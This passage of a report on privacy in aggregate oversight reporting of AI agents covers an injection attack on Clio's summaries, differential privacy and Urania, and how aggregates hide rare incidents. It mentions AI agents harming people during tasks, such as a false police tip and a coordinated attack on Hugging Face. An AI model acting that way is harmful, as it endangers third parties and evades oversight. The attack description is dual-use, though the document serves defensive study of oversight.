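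|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

Nearly all the attacker's answers were right. In the one-symptom tests, an AI model guessing from the same facts without the report was right for only 16% to 24% of the targets that the attacker answered. The widely quoted figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not designed for. With Claude models, the attack succeeded much less often, and less still as the data grew. The attacker also recovered 56 access keys from 100 artificial requests to write an app, but those requests had told the model to reproduce the key exactly.

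The researchers tested Clio's rating step separately. It flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the highest rating. This also makes the zero in Clio's original evaluation less reliable, because it came from the same kind of rating.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker could gain. It publishes a study's dates only afterward, so an attacker wouldn't know when to add conversations or what questions the study would cover. The added conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume and then get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this threat model is too narrow, because outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and malicious users reportedly already send AI services enormous numbers of conversations.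 They think auditors should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

The audit is good evidence that a stranger can't identify people from those three sets of results. It provides little evidence about attacks that add conversations, because the auditors received finished descriptions and couldn't influence them. For a service as large as Claude, though, sampling is a strong defense against these attacks. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, it will leave out the target's conversation 99.9% of the time, however many the attacker adds. An attacker would also need more accounts than in the experiment, because the copy required a minimum number of conversations but not of accounts.

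A company reporting on all its own agents' runs doesn't have this protection, so it has more reason to worry about the attack than Anthropic does. A customer can start a run by sending an email, and 5,000 runs a day is much closer to the size of the experiment than to Claude's traffic.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a report can reveal about any one record, whatever else the reader knows. The method adds randomness so that the report would have been almost as likely if that record had never existed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ by one record, M the procedure that produces the report, and E any set of possible reports. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and E,

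Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The parameter δ is a tiny allowance for outcomes that break the first part of the limit. It is zero in the example below.

Suppose that 12 of the company's runs last month disclosed another customer's details. The company adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centered on zero and has an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the random number might be 1.4, so the company gets 13.4 and publishes 13. If the run behind our customer email had never happened, the true count would have been 11, and the random number would have had to be 2.4 to give the same result. The probability densities of those two numbers are 0.184 × e<sup>0.0</sup>

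The likelihood of the result is 0.184 × e<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.123 with the run and 0.184 × e<sup>−1.0</sup> × e<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.045 without it. The result is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as likely with the run, which is the most that ε = 1 allows.

| ε | How much likelier one record can make a result | Average error in a count | Chance that a count of one rounds to zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
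| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 148 times | 0.2 | 4% |

An average error of 1 is negligible in a count of 150 but large in a count of one. The privacy limit holds even if an attacker has added conversations, because the definition covers every possible dataset. Each further statistic about the same runs weakens the privacy guarantee, so five counts with ε = 1 each give a total of ε = 5.

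### What Urania loses

Noise is easy to add to a count but hard to add to a sentence, so Urania, a system that Liu and colleagues built in June 2025, reduces each group of conversations to keyword counts. It chooses group centers with a differentially private method, adds noise to each group's size, and drops groups that fall below a threshold. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword totals, and another model writes a description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. This last step causes no further privacy loss because it uses only results that are already protected.

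The ε in the table is the total for all steps, including the choice of the keyword list. Topic coverage is the share of topics in an unprotected summary that also appeared in Urania's summary.

| Total ε | Topic coverage | Groups described |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not reported |
| 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | About 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | Not reported |
| 5 | 8% | About 300 |

Even the strongest privacy setting, which lost almost all the topics, allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. At ε = 17 the factor is about 24 million. These are worst cases, and Urania may leak far less in practice. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked it at ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. But at ε = 50, every confident answer was right when Qwen models ran the system.

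The descriptions also become vague. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected title for that conversation was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". AI judges preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely than the AI judges to notice the lost detail.

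Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so if a customer appears in 40 runs, the limit on their total privacy loss is 40ε, which is close to no limit. Razeghi solves this by capping each person's total contribution. If each customer can add at most 2 to the counts, noise with an average size of 2/ε protects all of that customer's runs together, though the report will undercount customers with many runs. Razeghi's system also measures concepts chosen in advance, so its figures can be compared from month to month. This works for tracking known kinds of agent failure but won't reveal new ones.

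### Why rare incidents disappear

Overseers most need to hear about rare, serious incidents, which these methods hide. The invented company from earlier, with 5,000 runs a day and one serious problem per 1,000 runs, has about 150 bad runs in a 30-day month. If these are split evenly among ten kinds of problem, each kind has 15 runs, and a minimum group size of 25 removes all of them.

If a report only includes statistics that cover a minimum number of operators, it can omit even a large incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, enough to pass most minimums for runs, but they all belonged to OpenAI. A report that required 25 separate operators would have left the attack out.

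Lowering the minimum doesn't fully solve the problem, because grouping can hide an incident before any filter applies. The false police tip came from a task to invent and carry out examples on web pages. Clio would probably have grouped that task with many similar ones under a title that didn't mention the police. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove something never happened. An aggregate report that mentions no serious incidents is therefore poor evidence that there were none.

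### Reporting rare incidents anyway

| Approach | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the minimum for serious incidents | What kinds of incident occurred, even if each happened only twice | Someone who knows a person involved may recognize them |
| Merge rare kinds into a broad category | A total, such as 31 cases of harm outside the company | A false police tip looks the same as a mistaken refund |
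| Add noise to incident counts | Trends, if there are many incidents | One incident is hard to tell from none |
| Review cases in a restricted channel and publish how many there were | How many cases reviewers confirmed and how many are still open | The public can't check the reviewers' judgment |
| Publish an account of a single incident | What happened and what the company changed | The people involved may be identifiable |

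Anthropic already uses a restricted channel alongside its public reports. When its safety staff run Clio, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorized people can see these results, and Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on a group alone. Anthropic used this channel to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation had broken its rules.

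For agents, individual alerts should also go to a restricted channel, since grouping can hide a single case. Reviewers would need the full trace of each flagged run and the power to stop the agent and notify the people affected. The public report could then include how many cases reached the reviewers, how many they confirmed, and how long the company took to notice them. An outside evaluator with access to the channel could check those figures.

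The company should also publish a separate account of any incident serious enough to matter to people outside it. The public learned far more from Anthropic's description of the false police tip than it would have from a count of one. The company should write such an account by hand and, where possible, consult the people involved before publishing it, because they lack the privacy protection that a minimum group size gives people in aggregate statistics.

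The report should usually give the exact number of confirmed incidents. This breaks any promise of differential privacy for those runs, so the report should say that the figure is an exception. The exact count normally reveals little, because readers who see a count of one learn that something happened but not to whom. But if a company with only two customers reports one data leak, the customer whose data is safe will know that the other's data leaked.
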